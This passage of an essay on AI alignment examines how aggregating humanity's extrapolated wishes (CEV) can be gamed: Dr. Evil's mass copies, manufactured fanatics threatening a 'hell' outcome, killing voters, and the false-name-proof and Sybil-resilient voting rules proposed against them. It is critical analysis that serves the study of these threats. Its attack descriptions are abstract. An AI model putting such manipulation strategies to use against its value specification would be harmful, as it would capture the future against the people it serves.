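This is negative once *s* exceeds 1/101, or about 0.99%. The majority would then rather have nothing than face the lottery, so if the fanatics make up 1% of the population, they can demand every resource in the universe in exchange for not creating hell.

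In the 100-member example, one such newcomer makes up 1/101 of the base and lowers the original members' expected value to zero. A second lowers it to −0.98, almost as bad as heaven is good. If one extremist is already in the base, killing any original member also makes the value negative.

More generally, if there are *n* ordinary members and hell is *h* times as bad as heaven is good, the attacker needs more than *n*/*h* extremists. With 8.3 billion ordinary members, that is 83 million extremists if *h* is 100, and 8,300 if *h* is a million. Dr. Evil could have stored only a few hundred uploads without compression, but 400 would be enough if *h* were about 21 million. An *h* that high is not absurd, because the AI would be looking for the worst hell it could devise.

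Yudkowsky specifies that the fanatics must sincerely prefer to do harm, not just be bluffing. An attacker who manufactures minds can meet this condition without wanting the harm himself. For example, Dr. Evil could design a few people who most want everyone else to suffer but would settle for a world that he rules. Their delegates would then bargain honestly, and the resulting compromise would put him in power.

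Yudkowsky's claim that such people could take the entire future describes the most they could demand, and they might get less. Suppose the two newcomers value hell at 1, harmless control of all resources at ½ and the original members' heaven at 0. If the delegates divide the benefits of a deal by Nash bargaining, with the random dictator as the disagreement point, the newcomers' share of the resources, *x*, is the one that maximises

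(1 − *x* + 0.98)¹⁰⁰ × (*x*/2 − 0.02)²

This gives them about 7.7%, almost four times their 2% share of the membership. They get more as the threat becomes more severe, and they get everything if hell is 2,500 times as bad as heaven is good. Cederborg makes the same point without numbers in the comments on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. He imagines a man who wants everyone else punished but will accept extra resources or influence instead, and says the man's bonus grows with his hatred.

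One commenter there thought the problem was unlikely to matter, partly because real fanatics are rare and partly because minds redesigned for happiness might be able to feel joy as intense as their worst suffering. Rarity offers little protection if an attacker can create fanatics. If the second argument is true, it would reduce *h* to about 1, so the attacker would need as many extremists as there are ordinary members. But people would have to redesign themselves before the negotiation, or the AI would have to judge hell by how they would feel after the redesign.

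Another commenter noted that the problem could arise without eternal torture, for example among five people dividing up cake and spankings, if one of them is a sadist. Under a random dictator, each of the other four has a four-fifths chance of cake and a one-fifth chance of a spanking. If a spanking is more than four times as bad as cake is good, they would rather cancel the lottery.

No one noticed this flaw for a long time. According to Cederborg, Arbital had described the parliamentary version of CEV since 2016. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who could not reliably see such a flaw was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that this might include him.

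### Other baselines

The threat of hell disappears if the baseline is that the AI does nothing. The original members then get zero if negotiations fail, no matter how many extremists join, and they would never agree to anything worse. But if a deal has to leave every member at least as well off as the baseline, every member has a veto.

That gives a different kind of extremist a lot of power. Suppose one newcomer wants resources for himself and is equally unhappy about any that go to others. If he gets a fraction *x* and the others share the rest, his utility is *x* − (1 − *x*), which is positive only if he gets more than half. Nash bargaining gives him about 50.5%, compared with 1% for an ordinary newcomer. If he minds other people's gains nine times as much as he enjoys his own, he must get at least 90%.

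Some people might refuse any deal. Cederborg argues that if punishing heretics is a moral duty, fanatics would rather have no AI than one that lets heretics escape. One such person would be enough to block every deal, whereas under the 90% rule it would take 12.

A veto also makes its holder a target, because when a deal requires everyone's consent, killing one holdout can help a party more than adding a billion supporters. A commenter on Cederborg's post pointed out that strong parties compare any deal with what they could get by force, and that some might do better by killing the minority who strongly disagree with them and negotiating with the rest.

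A more promising baseline is to divide the resources equally and forbid members to use their shares to hurt anyone. The envious newcomer would have nothing to bargain with, because the others would keep their shares even if he refused every deal. The fanatics could not threaten anyone with hell. An attacker who added *m* members would still end up with *m*/(100 + *m*) of the total, as under ordinary Nash bargaining.

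The ban on harm would have to protect people who do not exist yet, such as the artificial people whom Yudkowsky feared a selfish majority might hurt. If members could create and torture minds, the threat would return, because many others would give up a great deal to prevent the torture. In Cederborg's example, the lesser punishment is for the AI to create, for each heretic, an enormous number of minds that the heretic will care about, and then hurt those minds.

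Cederborg proposes changing which wishes count instead of changing the baseline. The AI would consider a wish about a person only if the wish expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of the AI considering it. This rule excludes the fanatics' wish to punish heretics and the envious newcomer's wish that others should have less. With two fanatics among 102 members, the original members then face at worst a 2% chance of getting nothing under a random dictator, so their expected value is 0.98 instead of −0.98.

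The rule is hard to apply because many ordinary wishes are about other people. If Steve is violent, his neighbours' wish to have him restrained is partly a wish about Steve, and he would probably not approve of it. It is also a wish about the neighbours' own safety, and the AI would have to decide which description to use. Cederborg accepts that it will often be unclear whether a design gives people this kind of influence. He considers this influence necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

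Cederborg also concludes, much more broadly, that no version of CEV for all of humanity gives Steve real influence over which wishes about him the AI adopts, because billions of other people decide that. He thinks Steve therefore has no reason to expect the AI to help him rather than hurt him, and that almost anyone in Steve's position should reject such a design. This seems too strong. Steve may have good reason to expect help if most people wish him well, and under majority choice or a 90% rule, a few people who wish him harm could not make the AI hurt him. The parliamentary model is so dangerous because its baseline multiplies the influence of those few people. But Steve's reason for confidence depends on who is in the base, and an attacker who can add enough people can change that.

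### Would extrapolation disarm the attacker?

In the cases so far, the added people want the same thing after extrapolation as before it. Defenders of CEV can reply, as Wei Dai's readers did, that extrapolation might reform an attacker and his copies. The extra votes would then go to a reformed version of him, who might even want the AI to ignore them.

In one such case from Yudkowsky's paper, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, but that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by his plan, so the AI would not count the killing among the things Fred wants.

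But the AI can reform Fred only because he already disapproves of his own hatred. Yudkowsky's method extends people's wishes about what kind of person to be and does not add kindness from outside. Yudkowsky thought most people have some wish to be better, but he called his reasoning for this worthless and took seriously the possibility that only 20% of humanity cares about being nice.

People who want to hurt others for moral reasons are a harder case than Fred, because they are not ashamed of wanting to. One commenter on Cederborg's post guessed that nobody would still advocate eternal torture after reflection, because those who do so now are confused. Cederborg disagrees. In a comment on *Managing risks while trying to do good*, he points out that the belief that heretics deserve to be tortured forever has recurred throughout history, and concludes that even people who sincerely try to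 do good can be dangerous. But this history is weak evidence about extrapolation, because people often reached the belief with limited knowledge and might give it up if they knew everything the AI knows.

Learning more could also make someone worse. Cederborg imagines an animal rights activist, Jeff, who is tolerant as long as he believes that other people eat meat only because they don't know enough about factory farms. The AI then shows him that most people would go on eating meat even with full information and plenty of time to think, at least if the AI could not provide meat without killing animals. Jeff decides that they are bad people who deserve punishment. Another activist, Todd, opposes all suffering and would oppose punishing them. The two men sound the same in a political argument, and only extrapolation reveals the difference. In a parliament with a random-dictator baseline, one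 person like Jeff could have more influence than many people like Todd.

Extrapolation might remove an attacker's cruelty but not his disagreement with everyone else. If he wants the universe filled with monasteries, he may become gentle and well informed and still want that. His 101 copies would then outvote 100 people who want something else, just as 101 sadists would.

This also limits the protection Yudkowsky's contributors could provide. If they vetoed humanity's CEV, the second extrapolation would leave out a tyrant's copies, and probably the fanatics too, for ignoring other people's welfare. But it would still include considerate newcomers who sincerely wanted to consult everyone and whose votes happened to serve the attacker. The contributors might also see nothing wrong with a future full of monasteries, and then the AI would never run the second extrapolation.

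If extrapolation reforms some newcomers and not others, its effect depends on the method of aggregation. Suppose 40% of the newcomers come round to the original members' plan:

| Method | Effect if everyone keeps their original aim | Effect if 40% of newcomers change sides |
|---|---|---|
| Majority choice | 101 newcomers win | Just over 500 newcomers win |
| 90% rule | 12 newcomers block the original plan | Just over 20 newcomers block it |
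| Random ballot | The attacker's chance approaches 100% as he adds more newcomers | His chance can never exceed 60% |
| Parliament with a random-dictator baseline, *h* = 100 | Two extremists make the baseline worse than nothing | Two unreformed extremists are still enough |

If half or more of the newcomers changed sides, no number of them would produce a majority for the attacker. Under the parliamentary model, however, extrapolation would have to reform nearly every extremist. Cederborg argues that the most influence would go to whoever still had the most insatiable wish to hurt others after reflection. Reforming only the milder extremists would leave those with the most bargaining power.

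An attacker who copies himself is less likely to see a mixed result, and one who designs minds can look for wishes that survive extrapolation. Defenders would then need a reason to think that every mind the AI would accept as human becomes kinder when it knows more, including minds built to be exceptions. Evidence that ordinary people do so would not be enough.

The reply may work better against killing than against copying, because ordinary people would survive the attack and go through extrapolation. If the citizens of the attacking country in Baum's example knew more and thought longer, the massacre might appal them, and they might want the AI to do what the victims would have wanted. But that would not bring the victims back or deter a government that expected its citizens to go on believing that the massacre was right.

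## Can an aggregation method make it pointless to add or remove people?

If a designer can't count on extrapolation to reform an attacker's copies, they could look for an aggregation rule that makes loyal copies useless. Researchers have looked for such rules since the early 2000s, because anyone with several e-mail addresses can vote several times in an online poll. They call a rule false-name-proof if nobody gains by voting under more than one identity.

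Majority choice does not make it pointless to add people. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives the example of one person who prefers A and two who prefer B. The first person can win by inventing two more identities. A random ballot fails too, because each extra identity adds another ballot to the draw.

### When extra votes cost nothing

Conitzer and Yokoo describe a rule for two alternatives that passes. If every vote is for the same alternative, that alternative wins. Otherwise, a fair coin decides. Someone who prefers A can face three situations:

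- Nobody else has voted for B. One vote for A is enough to elect it.
- Other people have voted for both. The coin decides, whatever she does.
- Other people have voted only for B. One vote for A forces a coin flip, and further votes change nothing.

Casting a second vote therefore never helps a voter. But if 100 people prefer A and one prefers B, A wins only half the time. No false-name-proof rule that treats the two alternatives alike follows the majority more closely.

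The situation is worse with more than two alternatives. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identified every false-name-proof rule that treats all alternatives alike and never gives a voter a reason to abstain. With some fixed probability, which may be zero, such a rule ignores the votes and picks an alternative at random. Otherwise, it picks two alternatives at random and applies the two-alternative rule to them.

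Suppose there are ten plans and every member of the base ranks the same one first. Even the most responsive of these rules chooses that plan only a fifth of the time, because nine of the 45 possible pairs include it. Hell never wins if everyone ranks it last, but if a single member ranks it first, it has a 10% chance, because one draw in five includes it and the coin then decides between the two plans.

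Dr. Evil would gain nothing under this rule by making a trillion copies of himself, but only because one Dr. Evil already does as much damage as a trillion. The rule also rewards killing. If 100 people prefer A and one prefers B, A has a 50% chance of winning, and A's supporters can make it certain by killing B's only supporter.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, asked whether a rule without randomness could do better if it only had to discourage people from repeating the same vote. They also required that nobody loses by voting. Suppose a newcomer has the same ranking as an existing voter. The existing voter must not gain from the newcomer's vote, and the newcomer must not lose by casting it. Since they share a ranking, the result has to stay the same. Such a rule can therefore respond to which rankings are present, but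 not to how many people hold each one.

This leaves no even-handed way to settle a simple disagreement. Suppose some members prefer A, others prefer B, and the rule chooses A. If everyone changed sides, the same two rankings would be present, so A would win again. A rule that treated A and B alike would then have to choose B. The rule must therefore favour one outcome in advance, for example by keeping the status quo unless everybody wants a change.

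If the AI decides on many separate projects, two kinds of threshold remain, according to an earlier result that Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite. A project goes ahead either if at least one member wants it or only if every member does. One newcomer could then bring about any project under the first threshold, or block any project under the second.

Even these thresholds work only if nobody's opinion of one project depends on the others. In Bonifacio and Fioravanti's example, a professor would gladly hire either Borda or Condorcet but expects chaos if both join the department. They proved that a rule that allows for any preference of this kind must lack some basic property, such as treating projects alike or being able to select every combination of them. People's wishes about the future probably include many such preferences. For example, someone might welcome much longer lives or much larger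 families, but not both.

### When extra votes have a price

Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, got better results by assuming that each vote after the first costs something, even if it is only the trouble of opening another e-mail account. Let winning be worth 1 to each voter, and let each extra vote cost *c*. If A has *a* votes and B has a smaller number *b*, which is above zero, their rule elects A with probability

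min(1, ½ + *c*(*a* − *b*))

An extra vote raises its side's chance of winning by at most *c*, the cost of casting it, so nobody gains by casting one. The majority is certain to win once its lead reaches 1/(2*c*). If people vote independently, the lead in a very large population nearly always exceeds that figure, so the rule nearly always follows the majority.

The result depends on attackers paying individually. Suppose *c* is 0.15 and two people support each alternative. If A's two supporters each cast one extra vote, A's chance rises from 50% to 80%. Each of them gains 0.30 for a price of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that withstands such cost-sharing, and it has to respond much less to the votes:

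| Votes for A and B | A's chance if attackers pay alone | A's chance if attackers can share costs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 65% | 57.5% |
| 4 to 2 | 80% | 62.5% |
| 5 to 2 | 95% | 66.25% |

In a large population, the chance under the cost-sharing rule is roughly ½ + *c* ln(*a*/*b*). If *c* is 0.1, a two-to-one majority wins only 57% of the time, and a majority must outnumber its opponents by about 148 to one to be certain of winning.

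For an extrapolation base, *c* would be tiny even if minds were expensive to make, because it is the cost of a mind relative to the value of winning, and the winner decides the future of the world. Suppose a copy costs a billionth of what the attacker would pay to win. Even under the rule for attackers who pay alone, a majority then needs a lead of 500 million to be certain of winning. A 1% lead among 8.3 billion people, or 83 million, gives it a 58% chance.

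Online polls can also check identities to make false names harder to get, but this would not help against Dr. Evil's copies, because each could truthfully show that it is distinct from the others.

### Keeping the status quo

Computer scientists call a fake or duplicate identity a Sybil. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, designed voting rules for online communities that cannot remove every Sybil but can limit their share of the electorate. The rules favour the status quo. A rule is safe if Sybils cannot change the status quo against the wishes of the genuine voters, and live if the genuine voters can still change it.

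For a single proposal, let σ be the largest share of the electorate that might be fake. The change goes ahead only if its share of the vote is more than

½ + σ/2

Suppose there are 100 voters and up to 20 may be fake. A change then needs more than 60% of the vote, or at least 61 votes. Even if all 20 fake voters support a change that passes, at least 41 of the 80 genuine voters must also support it, which is a majority of them.

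The price is that fakes can obstruct. If the 20 fakes all vote against the change, 61 of the 80 genuine voters must support it. In general, the change must win more than (1 + σ)/(2(1 − σ)) of the genuine vote:

| Suspected share of fakes | Share of all votes that a change must exceed | Share of genuine votes it must exceed if every fake opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
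| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |
| One third | 67% | 100% |

Once a third of the electorate may be fake, even unanimous genuine voters can't be sure of changing anything. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) proved that no other rule avoids this limit. For example, in an electorate of three voters, one of them fake, two vote for a change and one votes against it. If the fake voted against the change, both genuine voters want it, and a live rule must allow it. If the fake voted for the change, the genuine voters are split one to one, and a safe rule must keep the status quo. The votes are the same in both cases, so no rule can be both live and safe.

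An attacker can reach that limit in a base of 8.3 billion people by adding 4.15 billion copies. Dr. Evil's trillion copies would make up 99% of the base.

Designers also have to guess σ. If they guess too low, a minority of the genuine voters can pass a change. For example, if the threshold is 60% and 30 of 100 voters are fake, a change can pass with the support of only 31 of the 70 genuine voters. If they guess too high, they help anyone who wants the AI to do nothing. Raising the estimate from 10% to 30% raises the share of the vote that a change must exceed from 55% to 65%, even if nobody has made a copy, so an attacker who prefers the status quo might only have to start a rumour about fakes.

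### Giving copies less weight

Readers of Wei Dai's story proposed giving copies less weight. One version reduces the weight of any mind that closely resembles others, so a cluster of near-identical copies counts for little more than one person. Giving each copy a different brief memory would no longer help Dr. Evil, but he could make minds that differ in everything except the wish he cares about. Forty yes-or-no traits, such as whether someone likes opera, allow more than a trillion different minds. If the AI required any two minds to differ in at least three traits, he could make just as many by using 120 traits in groups of three and always changing a whole group together.

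This remedy is also unfair to people who happen to be alike. One reader compared it to an election with one vote per party, in which a tiny sect would have nearly as much influence as a major party. If 90 of 100 members share an outlook, the other ten each have a different one, and each outlook counts once, then the 90 together get one-eleventh of the weight. As under the false-name-proof rules, an outlook gains no weight when more people share it.

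Other readers wanted to weight minds by how much computation they use, or by their hours of unique experience. Dr. Evil's archived copies have barely run at all, so they would count for almost nothing. But Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions. If the average age is 30, everyone alive today has about 250 billion years of experience combined. At a million times human speed, 250,000 digital minds would accumulate as much in a year if they spent the time on different things.

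Weighting by past experience would also give a newborn almost no say and a 90-year-old three times the say of a 30-year-old. One reader suggested using each person's expected future computation instead. That would disadvantage the dying, and it is circular, because the AI's decision will determine who gets computing power.

A more radical proposal is to extrapolate every human who could exist, not just those who do. This would make both copying and killing pointless, since neither changes the set of possible humans. But that set is hard to define. The AI might start from a typical human mind and include every mind sufficiently similar to it, but whoever picked the typical mind could then steer the result. If the AI used the average of existing minds, the trillion copies of Dr. Evil would move that average 99% of the way towards his mind. Actual people would also have almost no influence over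 their own future, because possible people vastly outnumber them. And nobody knows how to extrapolate so many minds.

Another reader suggested that the AI first extrapolate a small panel of moral philosophers and let them decide how to weight everyone else. The panel could respond to tricks that the designers had not foreseen, and might well decide to count all of Dr. Evil's copies as one person. But someone has to choose the philosophers, and the reader's critics joked that an even smaller panel could choose them. A panel is also easier to attack than humanity. If eleven members were divided six to five on how to weight copies, killing two of the six would reverse the decision.

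Counting only people who were alive on some past date would make later copying pointless, but it would leave out everyone born since and reward groups that had already grown through conquest or large families. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, as a possible constitutional change, splitting one vote between a person and all their copies. This keeps their combined vote fixed but does not cover designed minds that are not copies of anyone.

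### Protecting the people who already exist

Most of these remedies don't protect the people an attacker might kill. Yue Yin, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, Bo An and Noam Hazon studied how to defend a plurality election against an attacker who removes voters in groups, for instance by shutting down polling places. The defender can protect only some of the groups, and the attacker then removes some of the others. The attacker can quickly work out how to stop a candidate from winning, but working out which groups to protect is NP-hard.

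The difference arises because the attacker can concentrate on whichever rival is easiest to help, while the defender has to hold off all of them. Suppose A leads both B and C by 10 votes nationally. In one city, A is 30 votes ahead of B and tied with C. In another, A is 30 votes ahead of C and tied with B. If B were the only rival, the defender would need to protect only the first city. With both rivals running, a defender who can protect only one city will lose the election to an attack on the other. In this problem, the defender faces the computational hardness that researchers had hoped would hold attackers back.

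Another defence is to keep counting people after they die. Meir and colleagues studied elections in which some genuine voters don't vote. Their rule adds imaginary votes for the status quo, and if there are no fake voters, one imaginary vote for each absent voter is enough to make the rule safe.

An AI could treat the dead as absent voters and count an imaginary vote for the status quo for each of them. Suppose 45 of 100 members want a change, and they kill 20 of the 55 who oppose it. The change still fails, because its 45 votes face 35 from living opponents and 20 imaginary ones. Under this rule, killing opponents never helps to pass a change, but killing supporters still helps to block one. If 55 members want a change and 45 do not, killing five of the supporters produces a tie at 50, and the status quo survives.

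The AI would need a reliable register of who had been alive, and ordinary deaths would make change harder as the register aged. There is also a trade-off between this defence and the one against copies. Meir and colleagues proved that a rule can be both safe and live only if three times the share of fakes plus twice the share of absent voters is less than one. If a fifth of the electorate is fake, fewer than a fifth can be absent. The limit is looser if the absent voters are a random sample of the genuine ones, but an attacker is unlikely to choose victims at random.

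### The contributors' veto

Yudkowsky's contributor veto relies on people's judgment instead of a threshold. It would protect everyone else if the contributors saw that an attacker had captured the result for all of humanity. Arbital adds precautions to keep the veto from distorting the results. The AI disregards any worry that extrapolated people have about the veto, and the contributors judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow, not whether refusing it might get them something better.

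If they reject the result, the second extrapolation leaves out anyone who would ignore other people's welfare if given unchecked power. Yudkowsky defends this criterion as a kind of poetic justice, because someone who thinks it is acceptable to act unilaterally has no grounds to complain when others unilaterally leave him out.

That is a good answer to a tyrant, but a weaker one to ordinary people who will never have the absolute power that would corrupt them. If 90% of humanity turned out to be selfish in this sense, as Yudkowsky feared, the second extrapolation would rest on about 830 million people.

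An attacker could also trigger the removal on purpose. Suppose the AI uses majority choice, and 60 of 100 members prefer plan X while 40 prefer plan Y. The criterion would exclude 30 of X's supporters but only five of Y's. An attacker who wants Y adds 101 sadists. The sadists' plan wins the first extrapolation, the contributors reject it, and the second extrapolation leaves out the sadists together with the 35 selfish members. Y now beats X by 35 to 30, and the contributors may see nothing wrong with Y.

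The contributors are an easier target than humanity as a whole. Their influence depends on how much they contributed, so a rich attacker could gain influence by funding the project. In Baum's example, where one country kills everyone in the country that built the AI, most of the contributors would presumably die. Any surviving contributors would then hold the veto, unless the AI could extrapolate the dead ones from records.

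### A standard from outside

Defenders can add members too. Shulman and Bostrom consider protecting humans from a digital majority by creating a supermajority of happy digital minds who want to uphold human rights. They recognise that people might object to engineering someone's preferences to secure their consent. In the election model, this plan is the same operation as Dr. Evil's, since both add voters whose preferences somebody chose.

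Most people would judge the two plans differently, and Baum asks where that judgment could come from. He argues that it cannot come from society's aggregate values, because adding or removing people changes the aggregate. If 101 copies join 100 people who oppose them, the original 100 would call the change illegitimate, but the enlarged group would welcome it. Using the base as it stood in 2000 only raises the question of why not to use the one from 1900.

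The replies to Wei Dai contain an example of this problem. One reader suggested that the AI commit in advance to destroying the copies of anyone who made a trillion of them, which would deter the attack and so increase utility. Another asked whose utility it would increase, because Dr. Evil would hold 99% of the weight.

Baum offers three tests for judging a manipulation. The first is whether the existing social process approves or forbids it, as a democracy forbids murder. The second is whether the manipulation makes the choice of members better or worse, as women's suffrage made it better. The third is whether an ethical theory that does not depend on a vote supports or condemns it. Killing people passes the second test if the rule is to count living adults, since the dead are no longer among them. If a dictatorship made its laws without consulting anyone, its law against murder would not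 express a social choice, so the first test would not condemn the killing either. Only an independent ethical theory would then condemn it.

Designers therefore have to bring in some standard of their own, which is what CEV was meant to avoid. The standard could be modest, such as a rule that nobody may gain influence by killing. That rule would be widely accepted, but this agreement could not be its ultimate justification. Baum also considers an AI that maximises experienced welfare and consults people's values only where doing so reduces welfare slightly. He acknowledges that an attacker might game this AI too, by changing how much happiness beings can feel.

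### If the copies are people

Copies may deserve the weight they get if they are conscious people with wishes of their own, although the defences against copying treat them as a fraud on everyone else. One of Wei Dai's readers argued that once most conscious beings are copies of Dr. Evil, it really does become important to give him what he wants, so on this view the fault lies in the universe rather than in CEV.

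Shulman and Bostrom discuss two principles that support the copies' claim. Together, the principles imply that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. Someone who accepts both cannot give a copy less moral status merely because it is a copy. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that ordinary democratic principles would entitle a digital supermajority to control taxes and property, and ask whether favouring humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. The copies did not choose to be part of Dr. Evil's plan, and democracies do not take the vote away from people because their ancestors gained a majority by conquest.

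There are some good answers to this. Dr. Evil's files may never have run for long enough to be conscious, and Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or a second instance of the old one. Beings can also have moral status without political power, as small children do, so an AI could forbid anyone to delete or hurt the copies without giving them a trillion votes.

The timing of a rule also matters. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would surely limit the machine's use, perhaps with quotas or by making parents pay a bond, so similar limits on digital minds would not be unfair. A rule that gives new copies protection but no extra weight would also remove Dr. Evil's reason for making them, if it were announced before any existed. The same rule would be much harder to defend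 to a trillion people who had already lived for years.

If they do have a claim, sharing resources treats both sides better than picking a winner. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds that benefit from resources far more efficiently, and giving those minds 99.99% and humans the rest. They think the last option might be at least 90% as good for humans as having everything, because the total would be so large. Nash bargaining with a trillion copies would leave 8 billion humans about 0.8%, 80 times their share in that compromise. But some decisions cannot be divided, such as whether anyone may create minds in order to hurt them. If each copy counts as one person and the majority decides, the trillion copies would settle that question for everyone.
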